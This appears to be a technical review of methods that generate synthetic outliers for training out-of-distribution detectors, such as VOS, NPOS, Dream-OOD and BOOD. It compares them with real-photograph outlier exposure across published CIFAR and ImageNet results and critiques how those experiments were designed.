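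If the random draws are 4.4, 4.6 and 5.0, the distances are 1.6, 1.6 and 2.0, so NPOS keeps 5.0, even though it lies between two training points. In the mathematical version of the method, a candidate counts as an outlier only if the estimated ID density there is below a fixed level. The practical version replaces that test with a ranking, so it always keeps some candidate, however close they all are to the training data. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS for a classifier that learns new classes over time, reports that the method can produce outliers inside the training data. The energy of these samples is very far from the level required of outliers in training.

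NPOS improved on VOS in a comparison that changed only the sampling. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on 100 ImageNet classes. They gave VOS the same classification loss as NPOS. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the detector accepted 5.8% of novel images with NPOS outliers and 15.1% with VOS outliers. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the gap was smaller, with 37.9% accepted for NPOS and 41.3% for VOS, and both methods had an AUROC of 91.2%. In this larger test, NPOS was better on plants and textures but worse on both collections of scenes.

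These detection scores do not measure where the outliers were. The evidence for their position is again a flattened map, this time for the class "hermit crab". The position of the ID data in the feature space also mattered. When Tao and colleagues replaced their classification loss, which packs each class tightly around a central vector, with ordinary cross-entropy and left everything else unchanged, the share of accepted novel images rose from 5.8% to 17.9%. Switching from VOS to NPOS sampling made about as large a difference.

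### When the most extreme sample is too extreme

Both VOS and NPOS draw many candidates and keep an extreme one, so drawing more candidates should move the outliers farther from the training data. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023) tests this with a normalizing flow, a network that learns the density of the features without assuming a Gaussian shape. Detection improved with more candidates, then peaked. The paper attributes the peak to very large pools, which can yield an outlier so far away that the model learns nothing about the boundary from it.

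The evidence for this explanation is the shape of a performance curve. Tao and colleagues found a similar curve when they varied the number of candidates per selected example.

| Candidates per example | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|
| 600 | 19.3% |
| 800 | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% |
| 1,200 | 8.7% |
| 1,400 | 10.6% |

The largest of 1,400 normally distributed values is typically only a quarter of a standard deviation above the largest of 600. If the distances of the NPOS candidates behave similarly, the outliers barely moved, and the differences in the table are unlikely to come from outliers going from too close to the training data to too far from it. The table gives one figure per setting without a margin of error, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

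The effect of σ² is equally unclear. A moderate variance worked best in both NPOS and Dream-OOD, which uses the NPOS sampling step, and a very large one reduced performance. Tao and colleagues suggest that a large variance may make the outliers overlap severely with the ID data, whereas *Dream the Impossible* attributes its own drop to outliers that are too far away. Overlap could occur if large random steps carried some vectors into other known classes, but this is unlikely in many dimensions. Images give some support to the explanation in *Dream the Impossible*, but NPOS cannot provide them because its outliers exist only as vectors.

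### Dream-OOD decodes the outlying vectors

Dream-OOD, the method in *Dream the Impossible*, generates outliers as images. The main difficulty is that its image generator, Stable Diffusion, takes text as input, and nobody can describe in words every object slightly outside a set of classes. Dream-OOD avoids this problem by sampling in the space where the generator represents class names.

The first step trains an image encoder whose vectors line up with those representations. Write T(y) for the vector that the generator's text encoder assigns to the name of class y, and z for the image's vector, scaled to length 1. Training minimizes

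−log [ exp(T(y)·z / t) / Σⱼ exp(T(yⱼ)·z / t) ]

where t is a constant, set to 0.1, and the sum runs over all known classes. This is the ordinary classification loss, with the similarity between an image and a class name as the logit. The text encoder stays fixed, so an image of a hen moves towards the existing vector for "hen".

Dream-OOD's second step is the NPOS procedure, which picks isolated ID vectors, adds Gaussian noise and keeps the candidate farthest from its k-th nearest training vector. The result changed little for k between 100 and 500.

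The third step rescales the outlying vector v to the length of the class name's original vector and substitutes it for the name in a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a [class]". Stable Diffusion then turns the altered prompt into an image. The researchers generated 1,000 images per class for each set of 100 ID classes.

The images are therefore tied to the ID data in two ways. The vector starts from an isolated training example, and the rest of the prompt still describes a photograph of one thing. But the filter discards nearby candidates based only on their vectors, and no later step checks whether the finished image shows something new.

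The distances are also hard to interpret. Noise with variance σ² in each of m dimensions has a typical length of σ√m. The name vectors in this version of Stable Diffusion have 768 dimensions, and the preferred variance for ImageNet was 0.03, so noise of length 4.8 is added to a vector of length 1. The result would point about 78 degrees away from its starting example, not far from the 90 degrees between two random directions. If 0.03 were the standard deviation instead, the noise would have length 0.83 and the angle would be about 40 degrees. Neither is obviously a small step, so sampling that starts at an ID example may not end near one.

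### What the generated images look like

As the variance increases, the images in *Dream the Impossible* drift away from their class. Images that start from "jellyfish", "ladybug", "beaver", "apron" and "strawberry" gradually turn into other things. The researchers tried variances between 0.02 and 0.2. At 0.2, the images were far from the ID data and helped less.

They also compared four other ways to make the vector, generating the same number of images with each. The descriptions in the table come from their inspection of the images, except in the fourth row, where the method determines what the images should show.

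| How the prompt's vector is made | What the images show | AUROC, ImageNet-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the class name's vector | Either still the ID class or something far from it | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| Noise trained to move away from ID features | Things completely unlike the ID data | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| A blend of two class names' vectors | Mostly ID classes | 90.8% | 87.1% |
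| Names of classes outside the ID set | Other named classes | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Dream-OOD | Objects that deviate from the ID classes | 92.0% | 90.2% |

Distance in the vector space is an unreliable guide to how new an image looks, at least for vectors made directly from class names. Given a vector halfway between two class names, Stable Diffusion tends to generate one of the known classes rather than a hybrid. Adding random noise can either leave the class unchanged or change the vector too much, with little in between.

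Dream-OOD has the best score in both columns, which fits its claim that moderately unusual images are the most useful. But the scores don't closely match the descriptions of the outliers. On ImageNet-100, using images completely unlike the ID data gave a score within 0.6 points of Dream-OOD's, which varied by about 0.4 points over three runs. On CIFAR-100, using the blends gave 87.1%, compared with 77.1% for the energy score on an ordinary network without outliers, even though most of the blends showed classes that the detector was supposed to accept.

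One possible explanation is that the detector may learn to separate generated images from the dataset's photographs, whatever they show. *Dream the Impossible* notes in a separate experiment that images generated from plain class-name prompts are centred on one object and differ noticeably from the original dataset. Learning this difference might still help the detector with test sets that look different, such as house numbers or textures. Where the outliers lie relative to the classes would then matter less than the method's design assumes. The researchers did not test this explanation.

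### BOOD crosses the border between classes

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, argue that Dream-OOD looks for outliers in the wrong place. An unlikely vector can lie anywhere around a class, and nothing guarantees that it lies near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another. Their method, also called BOOD, uses the same text-aligned space and image generator but finds that boundary explicitly. It moves an ID vector z in small steps:

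z ← z + α · sign(∇ loss(z, y))

The gradient ∇ indicates, for each coordinate, whether raising it would increase the classifier's loss for the correct class y. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each step moves every coordinate by α in the direction that makes the correct class less likely. BOOD counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It selects the 5% of ID vectors that need the fewest steps, moves them across the boundary, and takes two more steps before decoding them.

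On CIFAR-100, the share of novel images that the detector accepted fell from 40.3% with Dream-OOD to 10.7% with BOOD, and AUROC rose from 90.2% to 97.4%. Liao and colleagues report a much smaller improvement on ImageNet-100, where the share fell from 38.8% to 35.4% and AUROC barely changed, from 92.0% to 92.4%. Better placement may help much more on one dataset than on another, or the CIFAR-100 gain may have little to do with placement.

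The CIFAR-100 result also suggests that outliers made near the training data, at the borders between known classes, can help against dissimilar novelties as well as similar ones. The test sets were house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes, none of which closely resembles the CIFAR-100 classes. The share of house numbers that the detector accepted fell from 58.8% to 5.4%, and the share of textures fell from 46.6% to 5.1%.

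An ablation shows how much depends on the outliers actually leaving the ID data.

| Source of the decoded vectors, CIFAR-100 | AUROC | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ID vectors nearest the boundary, not moved | 7.8% | 99.6% |
| Random ID vectors, moved across the boundary | 89.8% | 44.3% |
| ID vectors nearest the boundary, moved across it | 97.4% | 10.7% |

An AUROC of 7.8% is far worse than guessing and means that ID images nearly always got a higher outlier score than novel ones. This makes sense if the decoded images closely resembled the ID photographs, because training would then have taught the detector to flag ID images as outliers.

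The result seems inconsistent with the Dream-OOD experiment, in which blends helped even though they mostly showed ID classes. The two sets of images may differ in style. *Dream the Impossible* found that images decoded from the vectors of real ID examples can resemble the original dataset, while images generated from plain class names look different. Using images that resemble the dataset as outliers would confuse the detector, while using images generated from class names would let it rely on style.

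Moving vectors selected near the boundary, rather than random ones, cut the error by three quarters, but it also narrows the range of sources. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so selecting 5% gives 2,500 vectors for 100,000 generated images, or 40 images per vector on average. When Liao and colleagues varied the percentage, a moderate value worked best. They attribute the poorer result with fewer vectors to a lack of diversity.

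BOOD's classifier is trained only on ID classes, so the boundary it finds separates one known class from another, such as apples from pears. An apple vector pushed far enough across that boundary may end up among the pears instead of somewhere new. Liao and colleagues found that as they took more steps past the boundary, some of their images turned into another class while others left the known classes altogether. Two extra steps gave the best score among the values from zero to five. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifier may misjudge unfamiliar vectors, and so place the crossing wrongly, and that the number of extra steps may be hard to tune.

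BOOD's steps are not clearly small either. Each step changes every coordinate by 0.015, which in 768 dimensions moves the vector by about 0.42, compared with an original length of 1. The paper supports its account of where the outliers lie with sample images and detection scores. It also counts steps to the class boundary to choose its vectors, but this distance from the boundary is only weak evidence of how close the finished images are to the ID data or to real novelties.

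### Bias towards the training data and the opposite complaint

Critics of synthesis object that its outliers stay too close to the training data, while several researchers who build these methods complain that the outliers are too far away. Both can be right because they describe different parts of the process. Every method here starts from ID vectors or a distribution fitted to them, so the known classes determine where sampling begins. How far the outliers end up from there depends on the variance, the number of draws or steps and, for images, the generator.

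The argument that synthetic outliers lie near the training data is strongest for VOS. If its Gaussian assumption holds, an outlier is hardly more extreme than the most unusual training example. The argument is weaker for NPOS and Dream-OOD, where the variance can be large enough to erase most of an outlier's resemblance to its starting point, and *Dream the Impossible* includes images of this. It is therefore more accurate to say that synthetic outliers are derived from the data than that they lie near it. Feature-space outliers would still lack evidence from outside the training data even if they were far from it.

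Synthetic outliers that lie too close to the ID data seem to do more damage than those that lie too far from it. BOOD's unmoved vectors reversed the detector, and the unlabelled image regions in the VOS experiments made it worse than an ordinary network. Pure noise vectors and images completely unlike the ID data both gave moderate gains. But blends that mostly showed ID classes helped, and noise trained to push VOS's vectors away from the ID data did harm.

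A distance measurement could resolve much of this. Researchers could pass held-out ID images, generated outliers and real novel images through an encoder that was not used to make the outliers, and compare how far each group lies from the training data. If the generated images lay between the held-out ID images and the nearest real novelties, that would directly support the claim that they lie near the boundary. The same measurement could show whether they surround the data or cluster in a few directions, which neither an average distance nor a two-dimensional plot of one class can reveal. Feature-space outliers have no image to pass through a second encoder, so they would need a different test. Researchers could compare them with the vectors of real novel images in the network that made them, and repeat the comparison during training as the feature space changes.

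## Experiments that change the source of the outliers

Researchers can measure how synthetic outliers affect a detector, even though it is hard to measure where those outliers lie. The direct test is to train the same detector once on synthetic outliers and once on real ones. Few published experiments come close to this, and most of those also change something besides the source of the outliers.

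### GAN samples and web photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2018, using synthetic outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them apart from real ones. They used code by Lee and colleagues, which trains the GAN together with the classifier. The generator learns to make images near the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier learns to have low confidence on them, much as in OE.

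The table compares three classifiers with the same architecture: one trained without outliers, one trained alongside the GAN, and the second classifier after further training on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. False alarms are the share of ID images that the detector flags as novel when it catches 95% of novel images.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 false alarms | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 false alarms |
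|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 32.3% | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| GAN samples | 89.6% | 37.3% | 69.3% | 66.2% |
| GAN samples, then photographs | 97.2% | 11.8% | 77.9% | 49.0% |

The GAN samples raised AUROC by about two points, and the photographs added about eight more. On CIFAR-10, the GAN samples also increased false alarms when the detector was set to catch 95% of novel images.

The table has no row for photographs alone, so it doesn't show the effect of simply swapping one source of outliers for the other. In the paper's main experiment, however, photographs alone raised AUROC by 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.8 points on CIFAR-100. The networks there had a different baseline, but the gains are large enough to suggest that photographs work without the GAN.

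The comparison may underrate the GAN. Lee and colleagues had trained and tuned a new network for each test set, using samples from that set. Hendrycks and colleagues used the code's default settings and one network for all the tests, because they wanted every test outlier to be new to the detector. Keeping the test outliers unseen is right for a novelty detector, but settings chosen for the new conditions might have worked better. The generator was also an early design that could not stably produce images like those in Tiny ImageNet or a large collection of scene photographs, so the researchers left both out. The result is good evidence against the GANs of 2018 but weak evidence about current generators.

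The researchers also tried a simpler kind of synthetic outlier, made by distorting images with noise. The classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. This follows from the density-ratio argument, because a noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and only the noise distinguishes the outliers from the ID data.

### How good does the real set have to be?

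The 80 Million Tiny Images collection is unusually large and varied. A synthetic set could be less useful than this collection and still be as good as the real data most people could collect, so it matters how quickly real outliers become less useful as the collection shrinks.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect of outlier variety by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are novel, and recall is the share of novel inputs that the detector flags. Their tests had one novel input for every five ID inputs, so random guessing gives an AUPR of about 17%.

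| Training outliers for CIFAR-10 | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Outliers from ten classes gave about 60% of the gain from the full collection, and going from 30 to 50 classes hardly helped. Thirty classes also contain three times as many images as ten, so some of the improvement from ten to 30 may come from having more images instead of more variety.

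Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, went further and reduced the set of real outliers to one image. Their task differs from the ones above in that the detector treats a single class, such as airplanes, as normal and images of any other class as novel. It trains on normal images and outliers, without class labels.

They trained two kinds of detector. One was an ordinary binary classifier. The other, a hypersphere classifier, maps each image to a vector φ(x) and uses the squared length of that vector as the outlier score. In its basic form, its loss is

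‖φ(x)‖² for a normal image, and −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for an outlier.

An outlier with a squared length of 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, but one with a squared length of 3 has a loss of only 0.05, so training moves outliers away from zero. Training also moves normal images towards zero, even without outliers, which may explain why this detector did better than the ordinary classifier when outliers were very scarce.

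The ordinary classifier had an average AUROC of 97.7% across 30 ImageNet classes with a large set of ImageNet photographs as outliers. The best earlier method without outliers reached 91.6%. Liznerski and colleagues found that about 256 random photographs were enough for the classifier to beat that method.

With one well-chosen photograph, the hypersphere classifier reached a mean AUROC of 79.3% over ten ImageNet classes. The researchers started with 64 random photographs and improved the selection over 50 rounds, training a new detector for each candidate and measuring its AUROC on the test set. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires having the novel images in advance. For the hypersphere classifier, the best single photograph worked roughly as well as 32 random ones.

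They also searched for the worst photograph. On CIFAR-10, the hypersphere classifier's AUROC was 77.7% with the best photograph and 43.3% with the worst. On ImageNet, the ordinary classifier's AUROC was 75.5% with the best and 26.3% with the worst, which is much worse than guessing. Photographs with colours similar to the normal class appeared more often among the worst ones. This fits the earlier evidence that outliers too close to the ID data can do harm, at least when there are very few of them.

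On this task, synthetic outliers would save much work only if they beat a few hundred random images, which someone could download in an afternoon. The advantage of real data shrinks when the normal data are more varied. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task, treating all classes but one as normal, the detectors needed more outliers to do well.

The benefit of using real photographs as outliers almost disappears in factory inspection, where the novel images show small defects in screws, bottles or carpet. With the full set of ImageNet photographs as outliers, the hypersphere classifier scored around 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while a leading method without such outliers scored around 99%. Several of the strongest methods on this benchmark train on synthetic defects. These could plausibly be a better source of outliers here, because photographs of cats and trucks contain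 little information about what a damaged screw looks like, but Liznerski and colleagues did not compare the two sources in the same detector.

### Generated images can beat narrow real sets

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that their generated outliers did better than real ones. They mainly wanted to make harder test sets, so they trained a GAN to produce images that look like the ID data but belong to none of its classes. They then tried the same images as training outliers.

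Two terms in the GAN's loss steer the images. One rewards similarity to training images, as measured by the internal features of a pretrained network. The other rewards disagreement among a group of classifiers with different architectures, all trained on the ID data. The measure of disagreement is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads evenly over the classes. Suppose that there are two classifiers and two classes. If one classifier predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the disagreement is about 0.37. If both predict (0.5, 0.5), the disagreement is zero, even though both are unsure. The measure therefore ignores images that all the classifiers find ambiguous in the same way, and picks out images on which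 they have learned different things.

After training the GAN, the researchers kept only images with disagreement in a middle range (0.4 to 0.8 for CIFAR-100). Images below that range might belong to a known class, and images above it no longer resembled the ID data. In the ImageNet version, the images they kept contain patches of the original objects in an odd order and show nothing recognizable.

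To compare sources of outliers, the researchers trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with the OE loss, using house numbers, CIFAR-10 or the generated images as outliers. They tested on Tiny ImageNet because none of the classifiers had trained on it.

| Training outliers for CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 AUROC | Wide-ResNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 83.0% |
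| Generated images | 84.4% | 85.6% |

Among classifiers that had not trained on the test set, those trained with the generated images also did best when the test outliers were house numbers or CIFAR-10. On house numbers, the ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 81.0% when trained without outliers, 83.0% with CIFAR-10 and 87.0% with the generated images. The generated images were made to resemble CIFAR-100, yet they helped the classifier detect images that look nothing like it. This is evidence against the idea that outliers near the training data help only with similar novelties.

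This is the cleanest design so far, since the loss and the networks stay the same, and synthetic and real outliers are used in separate training runs. But the real outlier sets are weak. The house-number images show only digits, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 hardly helps a CIFAR-100 classifier. The experiment doesn't include a broad collection such as 80 Million Tiny Images. The scores also have no margins of error, and the synthetic outliers' advantage over CIFAR-10 is only 1.3 points for one of the networks.

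Unlike the real images, the generated ones were also filtered by disagreement among a group of classifiers, which included the ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet architectures. Applying the same filter to a large collection of photographs would show whether the gain comes from generating the images or from selecting them.

### Dream-OOD and 300,000 photographs

An appendix to *Dream the Impossible* compares generated outliers with a broader real set, again using CIFAR-100 as the ID data. The synthetic outliers are 100,000 Dream-OOD images. The real ones come from 300K Random Images, a collection of photographs that show none of the CIFAR-100 classes. FPR95 here is the share of novel images that the detector accepts.

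| Training outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Dream-OOD images | 40.31% | 90.15% |
| 300,000 photographs | 54.32% | 91.34% |

The paper concludes that Dream-OOD "can match or even outperform" OE with real images. Dream-OOD is 14 points better on FPR95 but 1.2 points worse on AUROC.

The metrics can disagree because FPR95 describes one threshold and AUROC averages over all of them. Write a(t) for the share of novel images that the detector accepts when it accepts a share t of ID images. Then

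FPR95 = a(0.95), and AUROC = 1 − the average of a(t) for t from 0 to 1.

The average of a(t) is therefore 9.85% for the Dream-OOD detector and 8.66% for the one trained on photographs. Since the Dream-OOD detector has the higher average but accepts far fewer novel images at t = 0.95, it must accept more over some range of other thresholds.

A hypothetical example with 100 ID images and 100 novel images gives nearly the same scores. With the detector trained on synthetic outliers, 60 novel images score above every ID image, and the other 40 score below 25 ID images. With the detector trained on real outliers, 46 novel images score above every ID image, and the other 54 score below 16 ID images.

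| | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked wrongly, out of 10,000 | 40 × 25 = 1,000 | 54 × 16 = 864 |
| AUROC | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| Novel images accepted along with 95 ID images | 40 | 54 |
| Novel images accepted along with 80 ID images | 40 | 0 |

The detector trained on real outliers misses more novel images at the strict threshold, but the images it misses have scores close to that threshold. If a user can tolerate false alarms on 20 of the 100 ID images, this detector would catch every novel image, while the one trained on synthetic outliers would still miss 40. The detector trained on synthetic outliers is the better choice for a user who can tolerate only five false alarms.

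The actual curves may not have this shape, and the two metrics can't determine where they cross, but they do show that neither source was better at every threshold. One source "outperforms" the other only if it scores better on both metrics, and "matches" it only if neither score is worse by more than the variation between training runs. The appendix gives no margin of error, so the AUROC difference could be partly chance, but the 14-point gap in FPR95 probably isn't.

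The real outlier set was also three times as large as the synthetic one. This should have helped the real set, if anything, but the size difference probably mattered little, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 photographs worked nearly as well as their full collection. It is less clear whether both versions used the same training loss. The paper describes "the same training configuration", but it calls the real-data version outlier exposure, which has its own loss, and Dream-OOD normally trains an extra output to separate ID images from outliers. If the losses differed, the experiment compares two methods and does not isolate the effect of the outlier source.

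On CIFAR-100, BOOD reached an AUROC of 97.4% and an FPR95 of 10.7%. These scores are much better than those obtained with the 300,000 photographs, if the tests were the same. They probably were, because the BOOD paper reports the same scores for Dream-OOD as those given above. This is some of the best evidence on a standard benchmark that synthetic outliers can replace real ones, but it combines results from separate papers and involves only one real collection. It also covers only CIFAR-100, where BOOD's improvement over Dream-OOD was much larger than on ImageNet-100.

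### Comparisons that leave out real outliers

Some experiments that seem relevant to replacement compare synthetic outliers only with other synthetic outliers. In *On Outlier Exposure with Generative Models*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2022) sample outliers from low-density regions of a generator's distribution, a method that works for images and text without changes to the generator. They report that models trained on these outliers tend to be more robust to OOD data than models trained on uniform noise.

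That is a weak comparison, since uniform noise makes poor outliers in high dimensions. The result supports the view that the placement of outliers matters, but not the claim that generated images can replace photographs. According to *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.goe*, from the OOD detection library pytorch-ood, the CIFAR-100 version of the outliers is a set of 50,000 images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-100. A better test could use these images as outliers for one classifier and 50,000 photographs for another, with the same loss.

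Later work from the same group, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025), proposes an augmentation scheme for synthetic outliers that regularizes the classifier's energy function. Such a scheme could in principle apply to real outliers too, so a fair comparison would have to use the same augmentation for real and synthetic outliers.

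*Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares its own synthetic method, Confidence Amendment, with three methods designed for auxiliary outliers. Confidence Amendment starts from random noise and changes it in up to 1,000 small steps, each of which makes an existing classifier more confident that the image belongs to a randomly chosen class. It then trains a detector on the images from every step. The detector's target is close to uniform for early images and closer to the classifier's own prediction for later ones, because a classifier can become confident about an image that is still mostly noise.

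One version of the method uses the ID training data to keep the later images realistic, and another works without that data. The table gives the average AUROC over eight test sets. The scores without outliers come from the paper's main results.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 91.1% | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| DOE | 91.1% | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| DOS | 92.2% | 81.5% | 82.8% |
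| GReg | 92.4% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| Confidence Amendment without ID data | 93.6% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Confidence Amendment with ID data | 96.0% | 85.2% | 87.8% |

Synthetic outliers beat the auxiliary-data methods DOE, DOS and GReg on all three datasets, but those methods did not train on collected photographs in this comparison. For fairness, Zhao and colleagues gave them "the same standard OOD distribution used in our synthesis pipeline". That pipeline starts from normally distributed noise, so the auxiliary outliers were apparently noise.

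The scores fit this reading. GReg, the best of the three, is within 1.4 points of the energy score on a network trained without outliers. DOS groups outliers by their feature vectors to choose a diverse subset, and random noise contains little worth choosing. The experiment therefore shows that Confidence Amendment makes better use of noise than its rivals do, but not how the rivals would score with the kind of data they were designed for.

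The size of the advantage is also uncertain. On ImageNet, the version without ID data scores 83.5% in this comparison but 86.9% in the paper's main results, apparently with the same network and eight test sets. Its lead over GReg is 0.6 points using the first figure and 4 points using the second.

### What a clean swap must hold fixed

A better experiment would train four detectors that differ only in their outliers, using none, synthetic ones, real ones, or a mixture of both. The mixture is needed because synthetic outliers could improve a real set even if they can't replace it. It should contain the same total number of outliers as the synthetic or real set alone, since otherwise the extra data could explain any gain.

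The real and synthetic sets should be the same size, and the network should see the same number of outliers from each during training. These numbers can differ, since Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned so briefly that they often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images. Sets of equal size can also differ in variety. BOOD's 100,000 images for CIFAR-100 come from about 2,500 training examples, while 100,000 web photographs may show 100,000 different scenes. Since a synthesizer can always make more images, the most informative result would be a curve of detection scores against set size, like the ones Liznerski and colleagues plotted for real photographs. It would show how many real images are needed to match the detection score of a synthetic set.

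The loss has to be the same too. This is easy with generated images, which can replace photographs directly, but harder with feature-space outliers. A VOS outlier enters the network near the end, so it cannot directly update the earlier layers, whereas a photograph passes through every layer and can change all of them. One solution is to run the real photographs through the network and use only their feature vectors as outliers, without updating the earlier layers on them. That isolates the effect of where the outliers lie. A second run, with the photographs used in the normal way, would measure how much a practitioner loses by having no images.

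All detectors also need the same outlier score, chosen before the results are known. Reporting both AUROC and FPR95, stating which group is positive, and basing each figure on several training runs would prevent most of the confusion in the Dream-OOD comparison.

Tuning can easily favour one source of outliers over the other. A synthesizer has many settings, such as the variance of the noise, the number of candidates and the number of steps, and each is another chance to fit the test data by accident. Selection on test data can have a large effect. In the search by Liznerski and colleagues, the choice of one photograph changed AUROC by more than 30 points. Researchers should give both sources the same number of tuning attempts and the same validation outliers, taken from datasets that do not appear in the test. If those validation outliers are real, the synthetic method still depends on some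 real outliers, and researchers should report this.

Pretrained components can hide the difference between outlier sources. Liznerski and colleagues tested CLIP, which matches images with captions, by comparing how well each image fit "a photo of a [normal class]" and "a photo of something". Without any outliers or further training, CLIP reached an AUROC of 99.88% on the 30 ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning it with real outliers raised this to 99.90%. With almost no room for improvement, swapping in almost any other outliers that did no harm would appear to work as well as using real ones. On handwritten digits, the same kind of fine-tuning raised CLIP's AUROC from 59.0% to 96.0%, so a swap there could reveal a difference between sources.

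Synthetic outliers can also benefit from pretraining in the synthesizer. Mukhoti and colleagues used a pretrained network to judge similarity, and Dream-OOD depends on Stable Diffusion. Giving every detector the same starting network doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer comparison would also let the methods that use real data use the synthesizer's pretrained network, for instance to select photographs.

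The real and synthetic outliers should also have the same technical quality. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that outlier synthesis is biased towards low-level image statistics, such as colour and sharpness. A detector may learn to recognize these traces of the generator instead of new classes. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem with text, and detection improved significantly after they processed the outliers to look more like the ID data. Researchers could shrink and compress all the images in the same way, and pass the real photographs through the generator's encoder and decoder so that they carry the same traces. If the better-performing set then lost much of its advantage, the original difference would have had little to do with what the images showed.

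## Benchmark results on near and far novelty

A shared benchmark is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the outliers, because each method keeps its own loss and outlier score. But all methods use the same ID data and test sets, and the tables include detectors trained without outliers, so a reader can subtract the score a detector gets without them. Benchmarks also report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. In a comparison on 200 ImageNet classes, three synthetic methods did well on far-OOD and badly on near-OOD, the opposite of what is commonly expected.

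### The test sets and the real outliers

OpenOOD v1.5 has four standard benchmarks, which use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 (200 of ImageNet's thousand classes) and the full ImageNet as the ID data. On the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small classifier, three times with each method and averaged the results.

For ImageNet-200, the near group contains SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's thousand classes. NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group contains iNaturalist (photographs of wildlife), textures, and OpenImage-O, a selection from OpenImages. The real training outliers are photographs of the other 800 ImageNet classes.

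The full ImageNet benchmark, the largest, can't be used to compare real and synthetic outliers. It has no real training outliers because Zhang and colleagues had trouble finding images that don't overlap with the test outliers. They also lacked the computing power to run VOS or NPOS, which generate synthetic outliers.

On the ImageNet benchmarks, the researchers used 1,763 held-out OpenImage-O images to choose settings and which saved version of a network to test. Those images come from the same source as one of the far test sets, so this selection favours detectors that are good at far novelty.

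### What real outliers did on CIFAR

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training with real outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones. Their CIFAR results partly support this. The table shows AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, no outliers | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Energy score, no outliers | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% |
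| VOS | 87.7% | 90.8% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| OE with photographs | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% |

On CIFAR-100, OE gained eight points over the softmax score on the near group and less than four on the far group. A nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far an input's feature vector lies from the closest training vectors, reached 82.4% on the far group without training on any outliers.

The gain on near novelty may come partly from a shortcut. The training outliers for CIFAR are ImageNet photographs, as are the images in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets. The CIFAR images come from a different collection. A network could therefore flag Tiny ImageNet images by learning what shrunken ImageNet photographs look like, without learning anything about new classes.

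The CIFAR-10 results fit the conclusion less well, because OE also gained more than five points in the far group, whose images look little like the training photographs. VOS was within half a point of the energy score in every group except the CIFAR-100 far group, where it gained 1.6 points. Real outliers therefore worked better than synthetic ones in both groups on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they were clearly better in the near group and tied in the far group.

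### The reversal on ImageNet-200

*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2025) proposes SONA, which makes outliers by editing in-distribution photographs, and compares it with earlier methods on ImageNet-200.

| Training outliers | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None, softmax score | 83.34% | 90.13% |
| None, energy score | 82.50% | 90.86% |
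| None, nearest-neighbour score | 81.57% | 93.16% |
| Photographs of 800 other classes (OE) | 84.84% | 89.02% |
| VOS | 82.51% | 91.00% |
| NPOS | 79.40% | 94.49% |
| Dream-OOD | 80.62% | 92.29% |
| SONA | 88.38% | 95.87% |

Contrary to the common view, VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD all score two to five points below OE on near novelty and above it by similar amounts on far novelty.

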